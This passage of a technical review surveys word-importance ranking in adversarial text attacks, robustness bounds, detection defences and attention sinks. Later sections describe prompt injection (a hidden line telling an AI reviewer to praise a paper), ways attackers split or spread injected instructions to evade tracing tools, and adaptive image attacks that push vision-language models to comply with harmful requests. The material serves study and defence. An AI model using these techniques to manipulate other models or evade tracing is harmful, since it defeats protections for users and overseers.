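| Gradient | 33.2% (55) | 77.6% (189) | 53.7% (94) |
| Deletion score | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
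| PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
| Greedy search | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |

Compared with a random order, ranking words by deletion score raised the success rate by 19.6 percentage points with HowNet, but by only 3.8 with GloVe and 0.4 with WordNet. On short film reviews, the differences were 4.8 points with HowNet, −0.6 with GloVe and 0.6 with WordNet. So an attack that takes words in random order can do almost as well as one that ranks them, at least when it can work through the whole text.

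The random order also needed fewer queries, because it skips the deletions. With GloVe substitutes, it used 61 queries per success, against 189 for the deletion ranking. When Yoo and colleagues limited the number of queries, random order and gradients did better under the tightest limits, where the deletion ranking had not yet made up for the queries it uses on deletions at the start. Under looser limits, the deletion ranking did better than the random order.

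Ranking also let attacks succeed with fewer word changes, which the success rates don't measure. On reviews that every method flipped, attacks using the deletion ranking with HowNet changed 5.1 per cent of the words, compared with 7.5 per cent for the random order. With WordNet, where the success rates were almost the same, they changed 9.4 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for the random order.

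Ranking words by gradient gave mixed results. On SNLI, a test in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, attacks using HowNet substitutes succeeded 68.4 per cent of the time with the gradient ranking and 82.6 per cent with a random order. Gradients describe only the effect of small changes to a word's vector, but replacing the word often changes the vector a lot.

### Searching every position

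Greedy search tests every allowed substitute at every position, makes the best change, and then tests everything again on the new text, so it can find words that become important only after an earlier change. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best versions after each round (eight in the table). Neither tries every combination, which would be impossible for most texts. With W words and T substitutes for each, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, or about 1.1 trillion for a 20-word review with three substitutes per word.

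A ranking attack tests each word's substitutes once, so the number of queries grows in proportion to W × T. Greedy search may need as many rounds as there are words, so its queries grow with W² × T. Beam search multiplies this by the number of versions it keeps. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly doubles the queries for a ranking attack but quadruples them for greedy and beam search.

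On Yelp reviews with HowNet substitutes, the deletion ranking succeeded nearly as often as greedy search (91.9 against 93.2 per cent) with a tenth of the queries. With WordNet substitutes, it used about a sixth of the queries, but its success rate was 8.9 percentage points lower than that of greedy search. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search for texts of a sentence or two, where it needs few extra queries.

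Greedy search also changed only half as many words as the deletion ranking. With HowNet substitutes, for example, it changed 2.5 per cent of the words in the reviews that every method flipped, while the deletion ranking changed 5.1 per cent. TextFooler's premise therefore holds better for these reviews than its kind of ranking suggests. A very small set of changes can often flip a review, but deletion scores are not especially good at finding that set.

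Most of the information missing from the deletion ranking seems to be about substitutes. Like TextFooler, PWWS goes through the text only once, but it accounts for how well each word's best substitute works. With HowNet, it changed 3.1 per cent of the words, a result much closer to greedy search's than to the deletion ranking's. But its ranking takes so much querying to prepare that PWWS used more queries than greedy search in 8 of the 15 comparisons.

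### Why the benefit varies so much

Jin and colleagues ran a similar ablation and got a very different result. When the attack chose words in random order, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell only to 68.3 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the ranked attack. The attack's success rate was therefore about 21 per cent with random order and 87 per cent with ranking. The corresponding rates were about 14 and 87 per cent on AG News, and about 34 and 96 per cent on SNLI.

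The main difference is probably how many words the attacks could change. Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, so each unimportant word the random attack changed left it one fewer change for the important ones. Yoo and colleagues let both attacks continue through the whole text, so an attack that started with unimportant words still eventually reached the important ones.

Order can matter even without a fixed number of changes, because the new text has to stay similar to the original and each replacement uses up some of the permitted difference. This may explain why order has a large effect with HowNet. If HowNet offers substitutes for more of the words, replacing them in random order can use up the permitted difference before the attack reaches the important ones.

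*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) provides some support for this explanation. With all the similarity rules removed, the attack succeeded on 99.8 per cent of short film reviews when it used the deletion ranking and 99.6 per cent when it used a random order. Without a limit on the total change, ranking therefore made almost no difference to whether the attack succeeded, but it reduced the share of words changed from 20.2 to 16.4 per cent.

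Ranking helps so little with the strictest set of substitutes because that set offers so few options. At a similarity of 0.9 or more, the average word in the adjusted GloVe vectors has only 0.72 neighbours. Words with at least one neighbour have 2.63 on average, and the other rules exclude some of those. A word at the top of the ranking may have no permitted substitute, and an attack can quickly try all the options for the words that do.

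Berger and colleagues then tested an attack that chooses both the word and the substitute at random, keeps any change that helps, and goes through the text repeatedly. Under the strict rules it succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time with about 15 queries, compared with 17.0 per cent and 30 queries for the deletion ranking. With no rules it succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time with about 16 queries, but it replaced 37.5 per cent of the words, which a reader would probably notice.

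A ranking is therefore most valuable to an attacker who can change only a few words and has several usable substitutes for each. A limit on changes is realistic because in most attacks on text, the attacker also wants to preserve the meaning for a human reader. In such cases, the larger effect that Jin and colleagues found may be the better guide to how much ranking helps.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

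Recent attacks still rely on word importance, but many avoid measuring it separately for every text on the target model, partly because queries are limited. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) allowed TextFooler 100 queries per text against BERT. The attack succeeded on 47.1 per cent of short film reviews but only 7.1 per cent of IMDB reviews. Ranking the words in a typical IMDB review is enough to use up all 100 queries.

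Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, built a dictionary of word substitutions in advance for use on new reviews. They took 200 frequent words from the IMDB reviews, repeatedly attacked reviews that contained each word, and recorded the substitutions that appeared in successful attacks. Their program scores each substitution by how much it lowers the model's confidence, how often it has worked, its LIME score and how little it changes the meaning. On a new review, the attacker applies the highest-scoring substitutions first, then undoes any that prove unnecessary.

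This attack flipped 99.70 per cent of BERT's decisions on IMDB reviews with an average of 27.49 queries. When the dictionary came from a different but similar model, it still flipped 99.29 per cent with about 30 queries. Much of a word's importance must therefore carry over from one review to another, and even between similar models. The query counts leave out the preparation. The researchers fine-tuned the target BERT model on only 1,000 reviews, so the result may not apply to larger language models.

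The dictionary also depended on the direction of the attack. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" helped turn positive labels negative, but the reverse substitution did not reliably turn negative labels positive. Enhos and colleagues found only about 5 per cent overlap between the substitutions that worked in one direction and the reverse of those that worked in the other. An attacker can use a word's rank to decide where to make a change, but success also depends on the replacement.

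Changing one word of a document can also alter its position in search results. *One Word is Enough* (2026) reports success rates of around 50 per cent for such attacks, with documents in the middle of the ranking the most vulnerable. The attack uses gradients and has not yet been extended to search systems based on large language models.

Liu and colleagues tested their attack, SEP-Attack, on language models. It calculates deletion scores on surrogate models that the attacker controls, and contacts the target only at the end. This approach is difficult because changes that fool one model often fail on another. In a test by Li, Chen and colleagues, altered reviews that had fooled BERT fooled a LLaMA model only 8.7 per cent of the time.

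SEP-Attack combines the scores of several small classifiers to find changes that transfer better. It replaces words in order of importance until the text exceeds the limit on changes, then restores the original words that matter least until the text is back within the limit. Restoring words makes up for errors in the initial ranking. The attack repeats the whole process ten times with each of several weightings of the classifiers, then submits the ten most promising versions to the target.

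The attack succeeded on 65.0 per cent of Yelp reviews against Llama-3-8B, 72.9 per cent against Mistral-7B and 64.4 per cent against GPT-3.5. On AG News the rates were between 32.3 and 41.6 per cent. An earlier method that ran TextFooler on a group of surrogates succeeded on only 9.1 per cent of Yelp reviews against Llama-3-8B. Repeated replacing and restoring probably accounts for much of the improvement. In tests against BERT on AG News, removing the other new parts of the method lowered success by less than two percentage points. But Liu and colleagues did not test the attack without the restoring step.

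These language models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, as are the ones that Zhu and colleagues attacked using labels alone, with a limit of 100 queries. Their attack flipped 61 per cent of GPT-3's decisions on a sample of 100 short film reviews, but only 25 per cent of those made by the version of GPT-3.5 then used in ChatGPT. The results show that ranking attacks can work on language models with several billion parameters or more, but they don't show how well the attacks would work on the strongest current models.

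### Does the order matter on a large language model?

Li, Chen and colleagues ran an ablation on LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned to classify IMDB reviews. They used BERT-Attack, which ranks words by masking them one at a time and uses BERT to generate candidate replacements. They let the attack change at most 40 per cent of the words.

| Order of words | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA's own importance scores | 84.2% | 9.9% |
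| Importance levels assigned by ChatGPT | 86.9% | 9.2% |
| Random | 75.3% | 18.4% |

Ranking raised the success rate by about nine percentage points and nearly halved the number of changes. The gain in success rate was larger than the small differences Yoo and colleagues found in most of their tests, but smaller than the very large ones in Jin and colleagues' ablation.

For the second row, the researchers asked ChatGPT to sort the words into five levels by their influence on the sentiment of the text, without access to LLaMA's scores. This ranking worked slightly better than LLaMA's own scores and was much faster, because it took one request instead of one query per word. An attacker may therefore be able to guess which words matter to a sentiment classifier just by reading the text.

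It is also possible that LLaMA's scores contained little information. Li, Chen and colleagues compared importance scores for the same sentence on BERT and LLaMA. BERT's scores had clear peaks, while LLaMA's were almost equal, and they report the same pattern for other sentences. However, they give no measure of evenness, and they calculated the scores from the model's confidence. LLaMA classified about 97 per cent of the IMDB test reviews correctly, so its confidence may often have been close to its maximum, which can hide large differences between words. If the words had actually been about equally important, ranking them should have helped much less than it did.

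## Why looking for a few critical tokens can fail

Ranking attacks are based on the assumption that a few tokens determine the model's decision. If LLaMA gave every word of a review nearly the same importance, an attacker would have no reason to start with one word rather than another. The attacks also depend on the attacker being able to identify those few tokens and change them without breaking the rules on meaning and grammar. Finally, they depend on effects adding up, so that the words that matter most individually also matter most together.

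TextFooler relies on the first premise, as does *BeamAttack* (2023), which combines TextFooler's word ranking with beam search. The premise may not hold for a long review in which many words express praise.

### One attacker, two texts

Profiles A and B, the ten-word texts from the earlier examples, show how much the premises help an attacker. The words contribute 6, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and five zeros in A, and 1 each in B, so both texts have a score of 10. This time, suppose the decision stays the same as long as the score is at least 3, and replacing a word reduces its contribution to zero.

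In A, replacing the word worth 6 lowers the score to 4, which doesn't change the decision. Also replacing the word worth 2 lowers the score to 2, and the decision flips. In B, each replacement lowers the score by 1. After seven replacements the score is exactly 3 and the decision still holds, so the attacker needs eight. An attacker limited to two replacements succeeds on A but only lowers B's score to 8.

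There are 45 ways to choose two words out of ten, and only one of those pairs flips A. An attacker who picked a pair at random would succeed about 2 per cent of the time, so a correct ranking of the words helps a great deal. No pair flips B. If the attacker can choose eight words, all 45 possible choices flip B, so ranking the words gives no advantage.

With no limit on the number of changes, an attacker who replaces words in random order always flips A eventually, but needs 6.6 changes on average instead of 2. This agrees with the random-order tests on BERT, where ranking the words sometimes hardly raised the success rate but still reduced the number of words changed.

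The attacker also has to rank the words correctly. If a noisy measure ranks the word worth 1 above the word worth 2, the first two changes leave A with a score of exactly 3, and an attacker who can make only two changes fails. Such errors are harmless in B because its words are all worth the same.

Whether words have permitted substitutes matters just as much. If the word worth 6 in A has none, the attack fails whatever its budget, because replacing the other nine words removes only 4 and leaves a score of 6. In B, the attack can still succeed if any two of the ten words have no substitutes. A text that depends on one word can therefore be harder to attack than a text with evenly spread evidence, if the attacker cannot change that word.

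### Evenness and the margin

The same reasoning gives a rule for any model in which contributions add up. Let s be the score and t the lowest score at which the decision holds, so that the margin is M = s − t. Sort the contributions from the largest, c_(1), to the smallest. The least number of changes that flips the decision is the smallest k for which

c_(1) + c_(2) + … + c_(k) > M

No other k words can do better, because no others have a larger sum. The margin is 7 for both A and B. The two largest contributions in A add up to more than 7, but in B it takes the eight largest.

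A real substitute may do more or less than cancel a word's contribution, but the rule still works if c_i is the largest fall that any permitted substitute for word i can cause. If every substitute reversed a word's contribution, turning 6 into −6 and 1 into −1, each change would have twice the effect of cancelling the word. The attacker would then need one change for A and four for B.

For a given score s, margin M and number of words n, an even profile forces the attacker to make the most changes. The k largest of n positive contributions add up to at least k × s/n, and to exactly that when the profile is even. With an even profile, the attacker therefore has to change just over M/s of the words, which for B is just over 70 per cent.

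The formula also shows that an even spread gives little protection when the margin is small. Suppose ten words contribute 0.31 each. The profile is perfectly even, like B's, and has the same effective number of tokens. But the score is only 3.1, which leaves a margin of 0.1, so replacing any one of the words lowers the score to 2.79 and flips the decision.

| | Profile A | Profile B | Ten words worth 0.31 |
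|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Margin | 7 | 7 | 0.1 |
| Evenness (E1) | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| Fewest changes that flip the decision | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Average changes in random order | 6.6 | 8 | 1 |

This text is easier to attack than A, although its importance is spread far more evenly. The attacker doesn't need to rank the words or query the model, because any change will work. Two more words worth 0.31 each would raise the score to 3.72, and the attacker would then need three changes. Evenness protects a decision only when the margin is several times larger than a typical contribution, so we can't learn much about two models' robustness by comparing how even they are unless we also compare their margins.

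### The robustness radius

*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "maximum robustness radius" for the number of word changes that a classifier's decision can withstand. A classifier is robust at radius r on a text X if it correctly labels every text that an attacker can make by replacing at most r words of X with permitted substitutes. The maximum robustness radius, R, is the largest such r.

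R is one less than the fewest changes that flip the decision. It is 1 for A, 7 for B and 0 for the ten words worth 0.31. R depends on the model, the text and the list of permitted substitutes.

Nobody knows the contributions in a real classifier beforehand, so finding R requires a search. An attack that flips the decision with k changes proves that R is less than k. A failed attack doesn't prove that R is at least r, because a better attack might succeed. Proving that requires checking every text within r changes of the original, or showing in some other way that none of them changes the label.

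For a fixed number of changed words, r, the number of texts to check grows as a power of the text's length, but it soon becomes very large. A 215-word review with five substitutes for every word has 1,075 versions with one changed word, about 575,000 with two and about 204 million with three. Yang and colleagues had fewer to check because many words have no permitted substitute. Even so, on IMDB reviews that passed, checking BERT took an average of 3 seconds for one change, 4 minutes for two and 1.8 hours for three.

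They checked 200 randomly chosen texts of each kind, allowing at most five synonyms per word. The table shows the percentage of texts on which no permitted set of changes could fool BERT.

| Texts | Any 1 change | Any 2 | Any 3 | Any 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | not tested |
| Short film reviews | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

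More than 60 per cent of the IMDB reviews have a radius of at least 3, so no single word, pair or triple decides how they are classified. On SNLI, one well-chosen synonym can flip more than 70 per cent of the decisions. That test allowed changes to only one of the two sentences, and that sentence is usually short.

To find an upper bound on the radius, Yang and colleagues built an attack designed to flip a decision with as few changes as possible. It flipped 89.9 per cent of BERT's correct decisions on 1,000 IMDB reviews, and the successful attacks replaced 4.52 words on average. The radius of a typical IMDB review is therefore probably only a few words, although the review has more than 200.

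Random changes had much less effect. The researchers made 5,000 versions of each text by randomly replacing up to a quarter of the words, or about 54 words in an average IMDB review. That sample is large enough to estimate the share of versions that keep the correct label to within 2.5 percentage points, with 99.5 per cent confidence. For 90.66 per cent of the reviews, more than nine in ten versions kept the correct label.

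So BERT's prediction usually stays correct after dozens of random substitutions, but four or five chosen ones are enough to make it wrong. This looks more like profile A, where very few combinations of changes succeed, than like profile B. But it doesn't prove that a few words determine the prediction, because the attack also chose the best substitute for each word. A random synonym may leave the score almost unchanged even if the word itself matters.

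### When effects do not add up

The rule for finding the fewest changes assumes that each change's contribution doesn't depend on what else the attacker changes. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, examined what happens without that assumption. They treat an attack as choosing a set S of at most m words to change. Its value, f(S), is the highest score the attacker can get for the target label by changing only those words.

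Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. It becomes easy if the model is linear near the original text. Each word then has a fixed weight, and the value of a set is a constant plus the sum of its weights, so the attacker can take the m words with the largest weights. Lei and colleagues consider the linearity assumption unnatural for text, because a word and its synonym can have quite different vectors.

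They suggest a weaker assumption, called submodularity, under which changes have diminishing returns. If X is a set of changed words and Y contains X and possibly more, then changing another word w helps at least as much after X as after Y:

f(X ∪ {w}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {w}) − f(Y)

In that case greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible score. The attack can still fail. If the best set of m changes could raise the probability of the wrong label to 75 per cent, greedy search might reach only 47 per cent and leave the model's decision unchanged. The guarantee doesn't apply to attacks that use a fixed ranking, such as TextFooler.

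Lei and colleagues proved that two kinds of network have diminishing returns, but both are simplified versions of designs that predate the transformer. One is a recurrent network whose internal state is a single number.

Redundancy produces the opposite of diminishing returns. If either "brilliant" or "superb" is enough for a positive label, the label changes only after both words are replaced. Greedy search therefore isn't guaranteed to find a near-optimal set of changes.

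Partial redundancy is easier for an attacker to deal with. Suppose a review has a score of 7 and keeps its label as long as the score is at least 3. "Gripping" and "warm" contribute 1 each. "Brilliant" and "superb" contribute 5 together, but "brilliant" alone contributes 4.5 and "superb" alone contributes 3. The deletion scores are 2 for "brilliant", 1 each for "gripping" and "warm", and 0.5 for "superb".

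An attack with a fixed ranking replaces "superb" last. The first three changes lower the score from 7 to 5, 4 and then 3, and the label flips only with the fourth. Replacing "brilliant" raises the importance of "superb" from 0.5 to 3, so an attack that measures importance again after that change replaces "superb" next and flips the label with only two changes.

Measuring deletion scores again doesn't help when the words are completely redundant. If either adjective alone supplied the full 5, both would keep a deletion score of zero until the attacker happened to change one of them. Greedy search would replace "gripping" and "warm", reach a score of 5, and find no single change that lowers it further, although replacing the two redundant adjectives together would flip the label.

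Comparisons of search methods that use the same substitutes give the best evidence on how much importance shifts in a real transformer. Yoo and colleagues compared such methods on BERT and short film reviews, with substitutes from HowNet. An attack with a fixed deletion ranking succeeded 53.6 per cent of the time. PWWS, whose fixed ranking also takes substitutes into account, reached 73.6 per cent, and greedy search, which re-scores everything after each change, reached 78.6 per cent.

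Knowing about substitutes added 20 percentage points, and re-scoring added only 5 more. With the other two sets of substitutes, re-scoring changed the result by about one point or less. For short reviews, then, shifting importance seems to be a smaller problem for ranking attacks than poor information about substitutes. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may have approximately diminishing returns. That would help explain why beam search, which can recover from a poor first choice, reached only 81.2 per cent.

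Yang and colleagues found a larger gap on long reviews when they compared their own attack with TextFooler. Their attack keeps several altered versions of the text and, before each change, re-tests which position would lower the score most. When both attacks used the same substitutes against BERT on IMDB, theirs succeeded 89.9 per cent of the time and changed 2.87 per cent of the words, while TextFooler succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and changed 8.47 per cent. TextFooler's fixed ranking often missed small sets of changes that would have worked, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from re-scoring rather than from keeping several versions or testing substitutes.

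### Defences that correct important words

Some defences also look for a few critical tokens, so they can fail for the same reasons. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is designed to detect and repair altered texts. Its detector is a small network that uses importance scores from four measures, including integrated gradients, to classify a text as altered or unaltered. If the detector flags the text as altered, a corrector replaces the most important words with their most common synonyms.

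The researchers justify this with a short derivation. An attack that follows the gradient changes each word's vector in proportion to the word's importance, so it should alter the important words. The researchers treat word vectors as if they could change continuously, but a real attack has to replace one word with another.

The corrector replaces a word if its importance R_i satisfies

R_i > R_min + β (R_max − R_min)

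Here R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest scores in the text, and β is a number the defender sets. With β at 0.5, the threshold for profile A is 3, so the corrector replaces only the word worth 6. In profile B, the highest and lowest scores are both 1, so no word exceeds the threshold and the corrector does nothing. If the scores differed slightly because of measurement error, it would replace whichever words happened to score highest.

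The detector is less prone to this weakness because it uses the whole pattern of scores and could learn to recognise an unusually flat one. But after detecting an attack on B, the defender would still have to find most of the altered words to restore the original label.

### Tracing an output back to its source

An attacker can hide instructions in one of the many documents a large language model reads, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a researcher might hide a line in a paper that tells an AI reviewer to praise it. Somebody who notices a suspicious output may try to find the passage responsible by removing each passage in turn and checking whether the output changes. *TracLLM* (2025) points out that this fails when several passages are each enough to produce the output, because removing one leaves the others in place.

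In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured how large this effect can be. They inserted the same malicious instruction five times into long documents and divided each document into 100-word passages. Each method then had to pick the five passages most responsible for Llama-3.1-8B's output. Precision is the share of those five passages that contained part of the instruction. The results below are for MuSiQue, a set of questions with contexts of about 11,000 words.

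| Method | Precision | Time per output |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each passage in turn | 0.17 | 192 seconds |
| Average attention to each passage | 0.77 | 2 seconds |
| Testing each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 seconds |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 seconds |

Each of the five copies is sufficient but none is necessary, so testing passages alone works far better than removing them.

Attention does better than removal, but it has a milder form of the same problem because passages that support the same output have to share each head's total weight. Wang and colleagues call this attention dispersion and prove an upper bound on the weight that any supporting token can receive.

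Suppose m tokens in the documents support the output. Let q be the query vector for the first word of the output, ‖q‖ its length and d the number of coordinates in each key vector. Let λ be the variance of the m tokens' keys in the direction in which they vary most. The largest weight among those tokens, α_max, then satisfies

α_max ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) exp(−‖q‖ √(2mλ/d)))

If the keys are identical, λ is zero and the limit becomes 1/m. A single supporting token could receive all the attention, but each of five identical tokens can receive at most 20 per cent, and each of ten at most 10 per cent.

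The proof starts with the softmax formula. Removing all but the m supporting tokens from the denominator can only increase the result, so the largest weight is at most the share its token would get among those m tokens alone. If their raw scores are all within Δ of the highest, each of the other m − 1 tokens has at least exp(−Δ) times the weight of the top one. The largest weight is therefore at most 1/(1 + (m − 1) exp(−Δ)), or about 40 per cent for five tokens within one point of each other. The rest of the proof shows that Δ cannot be large if the keys are similar, because the raw scores are products of the keys with the same query.

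When the tokens are nearly identical, the limit falls as their number, m, grows. If λ stays fixed above zero, however, the limit eventually rises again, because m also appears under the square root. For example, when ‖q‖√(2λ/d) equals 1, the limit is lowest, at 70 per cent, with about six tokens. The proposition explains dispersion among near-copies but is of little use for many tokens with different keys.

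Wang and colleagues also measured the effect directly by replacing more and more harmless documents with malicious ones that all supported the same false answer, while keeping the total length constant. The average largest weight on a malicious token fell steadily as the number of malicious documents increased.

AttnTrace reduces dispersion by separating passages that contain the same instruction. It runs the model on a random 40 per cent of the passages and scores each of them by the attention it receives. It repeats this 30 times with new random selections and averages the scores. When five passages contain the instruction, a run that includes one of them will also include an average of about 1.6 of the other four. In roughly one in eight of those runs, none of the other four is included.

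AttnTrace also scores each passage by averaging only its five highest attention weights. Attention within a passage usually concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops, so an average over all 100 words mostly measures noise. The method therefore still looks for a few critical tokens in each passage, but it allows for many critical passages.

Removing the passages that AttnTrace found usually stopped the attack. With three copies of the instruction, Llama-3.1-8B gave the attacker's answer 77 per cent of the time before removal and 1 per cent afterwards. For GPT-5, the rate fell from 60 per cent to zero. GPT-5's attention weights are not public, so the researchers used those of Llama-3.1-8B instead.

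Attackers can also make passages depend on each other. Wang and colleagues divided instructions into four pieces that work only in combination and scattered them through the documents. RAGOrigin, a tracing method that scores each passage independently, had matched AttnTrace's precision of 0.99 on the repeated instruction, but its precision fell to 0.33 on the divided one, while AttnTrace reached 0.78. Each piece is necessary but not sufficient, so a method that looks for sufficient passages misses it, while one that looks for necessary passages misses copies.

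The researchers also tried to write malicious text that attracts little attention but still controls the output. They couldn't reduce the attention it received to the level of harmless text, and AttnTrace found it every time. But the test used only one malicious passage per document, which leaves little room for attention to disperse. It doesn't show how AttnTrace would perform against an attacker who optimised many passages to share the attention evenly.

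### Masking the most influential image tokens

The defence in *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is based on the premise that the attack depends on a few tokens. The researchers studied images with small pixel changes, which can cover the whole image, that make a vision-language model produce text chosen by the attacker. To test whether the attack needs all of these changes, they replaced short runs of image tokens with zeros, moving along the sequence, and recorded how often the attack still worked.

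Masking most positions made no noticeable difference, but masking certain narrow stretches sharply reduced the attack's success. In those images, the attack changed pixels everywhere but depended on a few tokens.

The defence, Gradient Token Masking, tries to find these tokens in one forward and one backward pass. The gradient of the first output word's probability is a natural choice, but it contains little information about the attack when that probability is already saturated. This happens if the attacker's text begins with a word the model would have used anyway, such as "I".

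Zhang and colleagues therefore use h, the model's last internal vector before it produces the first word. The score of image token j is the size of the gradient of h's length with respect to that token's vector e_j:

s_j = ‖ ∇_{e_j} ‖h‖ ‖

A high score means that a small change to the token would change the length of h considerably. The defence sets the 5 per cent of image tokens with the highest scores to zero before the model answers. This increased the average response time only slightly, from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

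In tests with five kinds of attack goal, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 90.5 per cent to zero on Qwen2-VL, from 99.1 to 1.6 per cent on Phi-3-Vision and from 99.6 to 1.3 per cent on LLaVA. It did less well when the attacker's first word matched the model's usual one, as 24.6 per cent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 30.9 per cent when the defence used the first word's probability.

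These results will hold more generally only if the attack depends on a small share of the tokens and those tokens have the highest scores. The researchers prove that their ranking approximately matches the ranking by the attack's full objective, but the proof needs strong assumptions, including that the attack moves the image vectors only slightly and that the direction in h that most favours the rest of the attacker's text is roughly the direction of h itself. The defence also stopped attacks with no limit on the pixel changes, where the first assumption probably fails, so the proof cannot fully explain why the defence works.

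The model also has to be able to do without the masked tokens. On MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, Qwen2-VL's score fell from 62.3 to 56.8 with the defence, even though the paper's main text reports virtually no loss. On a test about tiny objects in large images, accuracy fell from 67.6 to 61.8 per cent.

Attackers who know about the defence can try to make attacks that don't rely on a few critical tokens. In one test, Zhang and colleagues penalised the attack for high scores among the tokens that the defence would mask, which encourages the attack to spread its signal over more of the image. In another, they applied the masking at every step of the attack, so the attack had to find changes that worked without the masked tokens. The table shows success rates for attacks that try to make Qwen2-VL comply with harmful requests, at two limits on the size of the pixel changes.

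| Limit per pixel | No defence | Defence, ordinary attack | Defence, spread signal | Defence, masking at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32/256 | 82.7% | 0.9% | 4.6% | 19.1% |
| 64/256 | 68.2% | 0.0% | 26.4% | 31.8% |

The adapted attacks still succeeded less than half as often as attacks on the undefended model. But they had only 1,000 optimisation steps, so their success rates are a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. The larger pixel limit also helped the adapted attacks much more than the ordinary attack, perhaps because it gave them more room to place the signal in tokens that the defence leaves alone.

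A defender could respond by masking more tokens, just as an attacker facing profile B has to change more words. But Zhang and colleagues found that masking more than 5 per cent of tokens added little protection against ordinary attacks and made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

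## How attention is distributed across tokens

Attention weights in large language models look extremely concentrated mainly because a single token, which contains almost no information about the text, receives much of the weight.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention whatever its content. In most language models it is the first token, often a special marker at the beginning of every text. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that the first token in a model with 15 billion parameters received 46.7 per cent of the attention on average across layers, and 83 per cent in one layer. *Contribution Weights* reports an average of 70.8 per cent for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that about 80 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1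 405B form strong sinks.

It hardly matters which token comes first. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of seven models. In each model, more than 98 per cent of tokens developed the extreme internal values that usually accompany an attention sink when they were placed first, but they rarely did so later in a text.

An attacker who ranked tokens by raw attention would therefore often put the first token at the top of the list but gain little from targeting it. They usually can't change the token if it is a special marker, and if it is an ordinary word, its replacement will probably attract the same attention.

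### Massive activations

Massive activations are extreme values that occur in only a few coordinates of a few tokens' vectors. They can be thousands of times larger than normal activations. Sun and colleagues traced how they arise in Llama 2 7B.

The first token in a GPT-type model has nothing to its left to draw on, so it always gives itself 100 per cent of its attention. The early attention layers therefore apply the same linear transformation to it in every text, which turns its vector h towards a particular direction s. In the second layer, the small network that follows the attention heads then adds roughly

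λ_k (s · h)²

to coordinate k. The factor λ_k is very large for a few coordinates, so a vector that points along s gets enormous values there. For most other tokens, s · h is close to zero and little happens.

A few coordinates of the first token's vector hold very large values. The residual stream carries these values through the middle layers until one of the last layers cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. In those middle layers, the model rescales every vector to a standard length before attention. The large values make up nearly all of the first token's length, so its rescaled vector is almost the same in every text, and so is its key. Heads whose queries match that key give the first token a large weight.

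Other studies support parts of this account. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, also found two stages, in which the first attention layer marks the first token and a very small number of neurons then enlarge its vector. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token and the length of its vector both jump around layer 2. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer.

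Researchers still disagree about what triggers massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one explanation from earlier that year holds for only a few models, and that they instead appear once a single coordinate of the network's input passes a threshold.

Attention sinks can form without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and measured the sink ratio, the share of heads that give the first token a large average attention weight. An extra normalisation step reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but lowered the sink ratio only from 46.0 to 44.7 per cent. With a different kind of normalisation, the largest activation was 153 and the sink ratio rose to 61.0 per cent.

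### Why sinks form

One explanation for heavy attention to the first token is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 100 per cent, so a head with nothing useful to pass on still has to put its weight somewhere. If the first token has a very short value vector, the head can put its weight there and add almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. In this head, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest.

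Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require a model to concentrate its attention on the first token. In the example task, each sequence contains one trigger token. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. As the error of a one-layer softmax model approaches zero, its attention weight on the first token must approach 100 per cent at every non-trigger position.

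The proof is by contradiction. If the head gave noticeable weight to ordinary tokens at positions where the output must be zero, it would have to map many different tokens to value vectors close to zero. But at the trigger it must output the average of those same tokens, which it couldn't do if their value vectors were nearly identical. With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Attention that sets negative scores to zero and skips the normalisation can solve the task without a sink.

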